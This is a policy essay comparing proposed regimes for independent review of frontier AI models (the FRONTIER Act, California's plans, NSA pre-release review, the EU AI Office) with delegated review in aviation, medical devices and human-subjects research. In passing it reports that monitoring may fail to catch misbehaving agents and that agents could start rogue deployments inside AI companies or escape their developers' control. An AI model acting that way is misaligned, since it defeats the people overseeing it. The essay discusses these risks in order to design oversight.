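Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's monitoring fails to catch misbehaving agents. The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't block a conclusion in advance, whereas OpenAI could under its contract with METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO what it plans to do. The IVO then has a week to say whether the plan is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.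 The IVO must repeat this process at least every six months.

The IVO could demand records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its work would cover models the developer uses only internally. A developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. This would give reviewers far more access than anything in California's new laws.

Staff who speak frankly to an IVO would be less secure. The FRONTIER Act has no section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, although the much longer draft it grew out of, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did. An employee in Tomek Korbak's position at OpenAI would have to look for protection in another law.

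The bill also does little to make a developer act on an unfavorable report. The developer must describe the action it "has taken or intends to take", but it need not follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could make some fixes compulsory by regulation. Otherwise, the developer could publish the report, explain why it disagrees, and continue as before. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants to give the government more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

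An IVO that discovers a risk of imminent catastrophe must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To keep restrictions in place after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

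The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Alpine* favours this division of labour, in which the private reviewer reports the danger and an official decides. The difficulty arises when a report is bad but reveals no emergency. A developer with poor monitoring may be nowhere near a catastrophe, yet that is the best time to make it improve.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to publicly disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and verification for such risk, or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

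The parent draft's ban was broader than the FRONTIER Act's and covered state laws on how companies build AI models. It would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have blocked a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block that law, because the law has little to do with catastrophe.

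California's register of auditors might also survive, since it regulates auditors rather than developers, but its role would be smaller. If federal law displaced California's requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework, an audit of that framework would no longer check controls required by state law. Federal law would probably displace Illinois's compulsory audits as well.

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, because as many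 as eight committees would have had to handle it as a single bill.

They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its remit. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said leaders could combine the pieces for a vote in December. Saxena quotes him telling an audience, "It is a frustratingly slow process." Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

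Its ideas will probably outlast it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told the same audience that both the large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

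### California's November report

California is planning for the possibility that Congress does nothing. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* contains the recommendations that Governor Newsom ordered from GovOps. GovOps consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, whose influence shows in the recommendations.

The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and that licensed IVOs turn them into tests. This would restore the state standards that legislators removed from SB 813 and turn the optional title they created into a licence for compulsory work. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, reviewers would have sufficient access to assess a model throughout training, development and use, and would give the state their unredacted findings.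 The state could revoke the licence of a reviewer that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning reviewers instead of letting developers pick their own.

State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

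Other recommendations would help reviewers indirectly. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a figure outsiders would find hard to check without a reviewer inside the company.

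The report recommends funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to reviewers. This works against its other recommendations, because a more thorough review would incur a larger surcharge, and a developer that chose a cheap reviewer would save on both the fee and the surcharge. A charge on training runs or revenue would raise the same money without penalising careful review.

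The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health, as CalMatters points out. Its contributors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make those harms easier to evaluate too. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put incident reporting and "real shutdown authority into law".

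None of this is binding yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December. The FRONTIER Act could also override most of it, because the bill reserves compulsory IVO reviews to the federal government. The shutdown power might survive, because the bill makes its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe but does not mention state officials. A court might still decide that a state shutdown conflicted with the federal scheme.

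### Review by the NSA

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government itself to test AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. He told CBS News that the government should say "'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'" before a model's release (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*).

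The federal government already has a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework to require licences, clearances or permits. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds. The framework is still secret.

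The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

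The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

The deadline stops the government from blocking a model by doing nothing. It also means an overworked NSA would let models through untested. If five developers each released six covered models or major updates a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do. Two or three would be under way at any time, or about five if it extended them all. It would need a substantial team to manage that.

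The bill covers a narrower set of risks than the FRONTIER Act. METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside AI companies, and a review before release comes too late to prevent those. Misuse of weapons knowledge is also a different problem from an agent that evades its developer's control. Both bills could become law, with IVOs reviewing how companies manage their models and the NSA testing for dangers to national security.

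### The European AI Office

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public regulator power to test models. Since 2 August 2026 the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

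Under the EU AI Act, developers do not need the AI Office's permission before releasing a model, and notified bodies do not check general-purpose models. The AI Office intervenes when it has a reason to. This makes its task more manageable than the NSA's would be, but it may find a danger only after millions of people have started using the model.

The AI Office may also appoint independent experts to do an evaluation for it. METR's contract to assist the office is one sign that private reviewers can still have work under public review. A regulator can hire them for their expertise and still make the decision itself, and the developer does not choose who does the test.

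### Staff and speed

The FRONTIER Act would strain the supply of reviewers. METR is small and already works with several developers and the AI Office. An IVO could subcontract to specialists but would remain responsible for their work. A larger firm could, for example, hire SecureBio for the biology. The government would also need capable people to judge whether an applicant's methods work.

It is unclear who would do this work. The June draft devoted a section to CAISI, the federal body that already tests models, but the FRONTIER Act gives the job to the new Under Secretary and does not mention CAISI. The Act authorises no money for technical staff, and the only fees it allows would pay for keeping a list of large developers.

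A public agency can do skilled work if it can hire experts. CAISI's testers found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. But federal pay is far below what frontier labs offer, and an agency that reviews every model needs enough experts to keep up with every lab. California would face the same difficulty with fewer people, since GovOps would have to write technical standards as well as license the reviewers.

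Private review would delay releases less. The FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period, so a developer could launch a model the day after training it, without showing it to the IVO first. An IVO that learned something that invalidated its earlier approval would have a week to report it, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. Gottheimer's bill would slow releases by a month or two, but it would guarantee that someone could examine the model first. Thirty days would also be a big improvement on the four business days that SecureBio got for OpenAI's Astra.

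### Classified information

The strongest reason to involve the NSA is that some tests need secret information. US law keeps much of nuclear weapons design secret, so a reviewer without clearance can't tell whether a model's answer about it is right. The same problem arises with cyberattacks that exploit flaws the government knows about but the public doesn't. A reviewer without clearance may not realize that an attack a model describes would work against a military network.

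The FRONTIER Act does not give IVOs security clearances or a way to use classified tests. The government could clear individual reviewers through its ordinary procedures, but that takes time and would exclude many foreign experts. California cannot give its reviewers classified federal information either, so its scheme would rely on the federal government's cooperation.

A reviewer that relies on classified evidence can't publish its reasons, so outsiders can't check its work. The NSA's secrets are also much less of an advantage in assessing loss of control, because most of that evidence is inside the companies. It makes sense for cleared government staff to run classified weapons tests and for reviewers that can publish their findings to handle the rest of the review.

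### Political pressure

Licensing would make private reviewers depend less on developers and more on officials. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported. An IVO with a federal licence would have similar reasons to stay on good terms with the Under Secretary.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. Trump administration officials distrusted many safety groups for their ties to effective altruism, and an Under Secretary who shared that view could refuse to license such a group on the grounds that it wasn't independent enough. The group could challenge the refusal in court, but a nonprofit might run out of money before the court ruled. The requirement to consult the public on the licensing rules would help a little.

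The emergency powers have better protection against abuse. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of an order, and must publish every final order and its reasons, with necessary redactions. No other federal official, including the President, could stop a model by another route on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would make it harder for a White House to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company it disliked.

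Gottheimer's proposal has a different problem, because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and would have its own uses for a model that was good at finding software flaws. Foreign customers may doubt that its advice was only about safety. The NSA also answers to the Secretary of Defense, and if it kept its findings secret, the public would have trouble telling a sound recommendation from a political one.

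Politics could push state and European regulators towards leniency or severity. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, used the November report to attack Trump. A future governor might instead hesitate to shut down a company that pays a lot of tax in California. The European Commission enforces the AI Act and also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has attacked EU technology rules. The Commission might treat an American developer leniently to protect a trade deal.

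### After a refusal

A developer's options differ most when the reviewer says no.

| Decision against the developer | Immediate effect | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad report from an IVO (FRONTIER Act) | The report goes to the government, with a redacted public version | Disagree publicly and continue, unless regulations require a fix |
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | The model stops, or its use is limited | Ask for a hearing within 10 days; challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington |
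| Shutdown order (California's report) | The model stops | Ask a court to suspend the order straight away |
| Recommendations from the NSA (American AI Security Act) | Release generally waits | Carry out the recommendations |
| Finding by the European AI Office (AI Act) | The Commission can require fixes, or restrict or withdraw the model | Offer binding commitments; appeal to the EU's courts |

The FRONTIER Act gives developers little protection in the first weeks of an emergency. No court may suspend a provisional order before the Secretary replaces it with a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary, or someone the Secretary names, holds the hearing, so the official who stopped the model also decides whether stopping it was right. A company could lose 45 days of sales over a mistake. California's plan is fairer because the order would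 take effect at once but a judge could lift it within days.

There is a case for letting a shutdown order take effect before a judge reviews it. A model that is helping someone make a weapon could cause harm while lawyers argue, and few judges could assess the technical evidence overnight. A reasonable compromise would let a court review the order within a week and require the developer to keep the model off until then.

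In Europe, a developer that defies the AI Office risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day adds up to only $450 million over the life of a provisional order. The largest developers could afford that, so the threat of prison is probably the better deterrent.

An emergency order against a developer achieves much less once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The order would cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. For these models, a review before release is therefore far more useful than a power to shut them down.

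## Review authority in aviation, medical devices and human research

The FRONTIER Act would give private reviewers a kind of power that governments already delegate in other fields. In the United States, employees of aircraft manufacturers check parts of their employers' designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and ethics boards decide whether scientists may experiment on people. In the European Union, private companies certify pacemakers and breast implants. All three systems are decades old, and investigators have identified the causes of serious failures in each.

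| | Aircraft design (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Research on people (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The FAA delegates it to the manufacturer | A member state designates the reviewer | Federal rules require a board's approval |
| Who picks the reviewer | The manufacturer, now with FAA approval | The manufacturer | The research institution or the study's sponsor |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The institution or the sponsor |
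| What the reviewer may decide | Whether parts of a design meet FAA rules | Whether a device gets the certificate it needs for sale | Whether a study may start and continue |
| Who checks the reviewer | The FAA | National authorities, with EU experts | Two federal health agencies |

### How Boeing approves parts of its own aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new model of airliner, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. This takes a great many findings, such as whether the wiring meets the fire rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to make them all, and Congress lets it delegate some. For decades it relied heavily on individual engineers for this delegated work. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) proposed giving more of it to organisations, and the FAA adopted the plan the following year. The agency considers organisations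 easier to manage than large numbers of individuals, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

Despite its name, Organization Designation Authorization is delegated authority, because the manufacturer's staff act for the state. It works like this:

1. A manufacturer applies to the FAA, which checks its qualifications and approves a manual of procedures.
2. The manufacturer sets up a separate unit of its own engineers.
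3. For each new design, the FAA decides which findings to keep for itself and which to leave to the unit.
4. Unit members examine drawings and test results and decide whether they meet the rules.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work and, if it agrees, issues the type certificate.

*Organization Designation Authorization*, by Adams and Reese, explains that the manufacturer pays the unit members' salaries, but the members answer to the FAA when they act on its behalf. The Supreme Court accepted a similar division of labour for coal prices in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

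### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS could originally move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds as well, and a single faulty sensor could set it off.

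The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor readings caused MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push down the noses of two of the new aircraft, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people.

Delegation was part of the problem. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing's unit, and several FAA engineers learned how powerful the software had become only after the first crash. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four unit members had known about the test and had not told the FAA.

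In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that supervised them had roughly 40 people for about 1,500 unit members.

But the FAA also misjudged how much training pilots needed, a decision it had kept for itself. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was making that decision. As a result, US airlines' pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. The House investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Replacing private AI reviewers with the NSA would not remove either danger, because the NSA would also depend on developers for information about training and safety tests.

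### Five years of repairs

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical systems, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the unit members selected by type certificate holders and give those members FAA advisers. Managers may not interfere with unit members' work.

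The FAA was slow to put all this into its procedures. It issued a temporary notice about interference, *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members (UM)* (2022), nearly two years after the law passed, and fully revised its delegation order only in autumn 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, the revised order explicitly allows unit members to communicate with the FAA and includes the new rules on approval and advisers. In March 2026, the FAA began carrying out another legal requirement, ethics training for everyone in a unit, with *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026).

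It's hard to say how well the reforms have worked. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still influence members' pay and furlough rankings.

A month before that report, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. A design review could not have caught this factory error. After the second MAX crash, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

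The protections Congress added after the MAX crashes could be useful in AI. A law could give some of a developer's safety staff duties to a regulator, let them contact it directly, and punish managers who interfere. If Tomek Korbak had held a post at OpenAI like that of a Boeing unit member, the law would have protected what he told the regulator, though not necessarily what he told METR.

The delegation itself would be harder to copy for AI. The FAA can let others make findings on its behalf because it has detailed written rules for aircraft, and it can require those findings because airlines can't fly a design it has not certified. No US agency has comparable rules for frontier models or a general power to approve them.

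### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

EU member states designate private companies as notified bodies, and a manufacturer that wants to sell a high-risk medical device anywhere in the EU hires one of them. The notified body examines the design and the manufacturer's quality system. If it is satisfied, it issues the certificate itself, as the EU has no equivalent of the FAA for most medical devices. If the manufacturer later stops meeting the requirements and does not correct the problem, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have no comparable power.

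Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit beforehand. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

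Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. The manufacturer, PIP, was insolvent. Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland could have learned from PIP's invoices and delivery notes that PIP wasn't using approved silicone. Two German courts ruled against her. The appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland's contract was with PIP and did not protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Schmitt appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what TÜV Rheinland had been required to do.

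The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court reasoned that otherwise a notified body could ignore such evidence, and its duty to withdraw certificates would have no effect. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

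Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a case brought by other women, a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The duty to be alert is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have exposed PIP on its own. A certifier that announces its visits and doesn't read invoices won't come across much evidence. An AI reviewer has the same problem if it sees only the models and documents that a developer selects. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem, because an IVO could demand records and interview staff. But it would help victims less, because it protects IVOs from most lawsuits.

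### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

After the scandal, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such audits compulsory, though only once every five years. It also required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body apply for a new designation, with EU experts helping national authorities vet the applicants.

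About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices before the reforms, but only 36 had a designation under the new regulation at the start of 2023. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates and received 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it asked for more time. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire between then and May 2024.

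EU legislators extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* reports that the EU has extended the transition several times because notified bodies lacked capacity. The extensions kept useful products available to patients but also kept many devices on the market under certificates from the system that had failed to catch PIP.

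In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules and reducing the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). A device certificate now lasts at most five years. The UK government says that under the proposal most certificates would have no time limit, though notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews and audits.

Congress could easily repeat this mistake with AI. A strict licence test reduces the number of reviewers at the same time as a legal duty creates more work for them, and frontier AI has far fewer reviewers to begin with than the medical device industry had. The FRONTIER Act's one-year delay after the first licence is a useful precaution, but it leaves a choice between weak tests for reviewers and a long wait. Congress could shorten the wait by paying to train reviewers before the duty starts.

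Long-lasting certificates suit medical devices better than frontier models. A manufacturer may make the same implant for many years, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months. A five-year certificate for an AI model would usually outlast interest in the model and would not cover its successors.

### Notified bodies in the AI Act

The EU has reused notified bodies in its AI Act, but only for certain "high-risk" AI systems. Developers of these systems must meet requirements for training data, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. Some systems are high-risk because they serve as safety components in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment. Others are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring, lending, education or biometrics.

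| AI system | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, lending or education | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that fully follows official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system where standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
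| AI safety component in a medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body, as part of its assessment of the device | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | No notified body; the European AI Office may evaluate it | Not applicable |

Under *Article 43* of the AI Act, a developer that needs a notified body for a biometric system may choose any of them, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, a public authority acts as the notified body.

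Hiring software is regulated surprisingly lightly. New York City requires an independent audit but enforces the requirement poorly, while the EU will let developers assess their own compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Even after the new dates, a developer needs no new certificate to keep selling a type of system that was already on the market, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption makes sense for a scanner with fixed software. For AI that the developer updates often, it may end quickly or discourage improvements.

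Legislators seem to have learned from the shortage of device certifiers. A notified body that already assesses products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them before it has a separate AI designation, provided that authorities have already checked its independence and competence against certain AI Act requirements. It must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows, it can use a single application for both designations. This should save time, but a body with expertise in medical devices may know little about machine learning.

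Designations will specify the kinds of products and AI technologies that a body may assess. California could do the same. SB 813 defines an IVO by its expertise in AI risks generally, but a reviewer with deep knowledge of biological weapons may be poor at judging whether a model could escape its developer's control. With separate designations, customers would know which kinds of expertise GovOps had checked.

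The European Commission had wanted to take medical devices largely out of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz reports that the member states' governments and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them in. But they moved machinery out, and the Commission must add similar AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The amendments also change who picks the reviewer in a few cases. Suppose OpenAI built a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and needed an outside assessment to sell it in the EU. OpenAI would apply to the Commission, which would assign the assessment to a notified body. The notified body would act on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission could remove it immediately for poor work. OpenAI would still pay the notified body directly. A smaller company that built a similar system on OpenAI's model could normally choose its own notified body. The Commission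 also assigns the reviewer for high-risk AI in very large online platforms and search engines, if that AI needs an outside assessment.

This arrangement could also work for frontier models, because it lets a regulator use private experts without letting the developer choose them. The experts would still need a standard to apply. The AI Act provides for such standards in biometrics, but nobody has agreed on one for loss of control.

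### Boards that can stop a study

Research on human subjects usually cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB) has reviewed and approved the study plan. Congress required such boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal. The US Public Health Service had observed hundreds of African American men in a study of untreated syphilis, and did not offer the infected men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

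The 1974 law applied to research with federal health funding. The Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal agencies, now governs most federally funded research on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for tests of drugs and devices, regardless of who funds the tests.

An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members with varied backgrounds. For riskier studies, a majority must meet, including at least one member who isn't a scientist. The board considers whether the researchers have minimised the risks, will select participants fairly, and will tell them enough to make an informed choice. It can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. A university's managers cannot approve a study that its IRB has rejected.

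Most IRBs belong to universities, hospitals or other research institutions. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 active boards in the United States in 2021. More than half were at universities, and only 2% were independent, meaning unconnected to any organisation that did or sponsored research.

### The fictitious device and the fictitious board

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) revealed that it had tested independent IRBs undercover. Its investigators made up a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' bodies after an operation, and sent a study plan to three boards. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. After the exposure, the board that approved it agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common careless approval was, but the test showed that a sponsor could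 get a bad study approved by trying more than one board.

The investigators also registered a made-up IRB with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees federally supported research. Health department officials explained that they did not check whether the information was true, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it would be worthwhile. OHRP then stated on its website that registration did not mean it had evaluated a board's competence.

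California plans to put a similar disclaimer on its register of AI auditors. Under AB 1405, applicants submit more information than OHRP asked for, but GovOps does not have to verify it before registering them. A fictitious auditor might well be registered. GovOps could prevent this with little effort by contacting a few past clients and checking that the auditor's staff exist.

Federal supervision of real boards is also limited. GAO found that the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. OHRP completed about seven a year, covering less than 1%, although its inspections were more thorough. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports reform, argues in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* that both agencies largely depend on boards to report their own violations.

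One inspection concerned a trial at 22 US hospitals between 2004 and 2009, in which doctors gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. Babies who received less oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. In 2013 OHRP found that the IRB at the lead hospital had approved consent forms that did not tell parents about all the foreseeable risks. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health publicly defended the trial. OHRP put its enforcement on hold until it could issue guidance on what counted as a foreseeable risk, which it was still finishing in January 2023.

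Neither agency has measured how well IRBs protect people. GAO found that no validated measures exist, and that it is hard to separate an IRB's effect from that of researchers, sponsors and regulators. A government can track the number and length of reviews without learning whether they prevented any harm, and the same is true for reviews of catastrophic AI risks.

The power to refuse would still be useful for AI. A developer could submit a plan for a dangerous training run or an experiment with autonomous agents, and a board could demand better containment before the work began. Unlike a review before public release, this could help prevent rogue deployments inside the company. A rule against managers overriding the board would also give the company's internal safety committee much more than an advisory role.

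An institutional review board (IRB) protects identifiable participants, who can read the consent form and decline, while the people at risk from an AI experiment may never hear of it. An IRB can also compare a proposed drug trial with thousands of earlier ones. A board reviewing the first experiment on a new kind of agent would have much less evidence to draw on, so it would probably need to approve small steps and examine the results of each before allowing the next.

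### Faster boards and fewer firms

Independent boards have taken over much of the review of research on new drugs. Their share of the US drug research in GAO's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have exaggerated the change, since universities and hospitals cut back their research in 2020 and 2021, but the share had already been growing for years. The data leave out medical devices and come from forms that researchers submit voluntarily.

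Speed is a large part of the appeal of independent boards. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted in 1998 that they were organised to give commercial sponsors quick decisions. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to approve a study, compared with about 18 weeks for two institutional boards. Institutional boards often depend on unpaid doctors and professors who have other jobs, and some try to improve the science as well as protect the participants.

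Private equity firms invested in independent boards and merged many of them. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share of the drug research in 2021, or about 44% of all the research in the data. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026) warns that private equity ownership can create conflicts of interest. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that profit and speed could distract boards from protecting participants. Others pointed out that the large firms had well-trained staff and enough money to do the job properly.

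University boards also have conflicts of interest. In a 2015 survey of academic IRB members, a quarter of those who had a conflict said they had voted on the study concerned. Independent boards told GAO that they keep reviewers separate from the business side, for instance by barring sales staff from meetings and barring members from owning shares in the company. For-profit AI evaluators could adopt these rules without waiting for a law.

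Federal rules have also helped independent boards. For a drug trial at 30 hospitals, 30 IRBs might once have reviewed the same plan and asked for different changes. The FDA recommended using a single board for such trials in 2006. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began to expect it for the multi-site studies it funded, and since January 2020 the Common Rule has generally required it for federally supported research involving more than one US institution. In 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for research it regulates. Any qualified IRB can serve as the single board, but independent boards often get the work because they have more staff and more experience reviewing multi-site studies.

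SB 813 tries to prevent similar duplication in AI audits by accepting suitable reports from elsewhere. That would save developers and reviewers a lot of work but also make one reviewer's mistake more harmful. When each hospital used its own board, one board could still catch a dangerous study that another had missed.

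## How one official reviewer could crowd out the others

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes only if it still has clients, access and money. Recognizing one reviewer officially can take these away from the others, even when the law lets them keep working. This crowding out can happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose that Larkspur, the hypothetical nonprofit in Oakland, has no designation, and that GovOps designates a competitor called Alder as California's first IVO. Nothing in SB 813 stops Larkspur from testing models, but it might still lose much of its work.

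### The review budget

A developer has a limited budget for outside review. If hiring one reviewer brings legal protection and hiring another does not, the developer's lawyers will recommend the first, even if the second would find more problems. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have had this effect, because only a designated body could issue the certificate that blocked injury claims.

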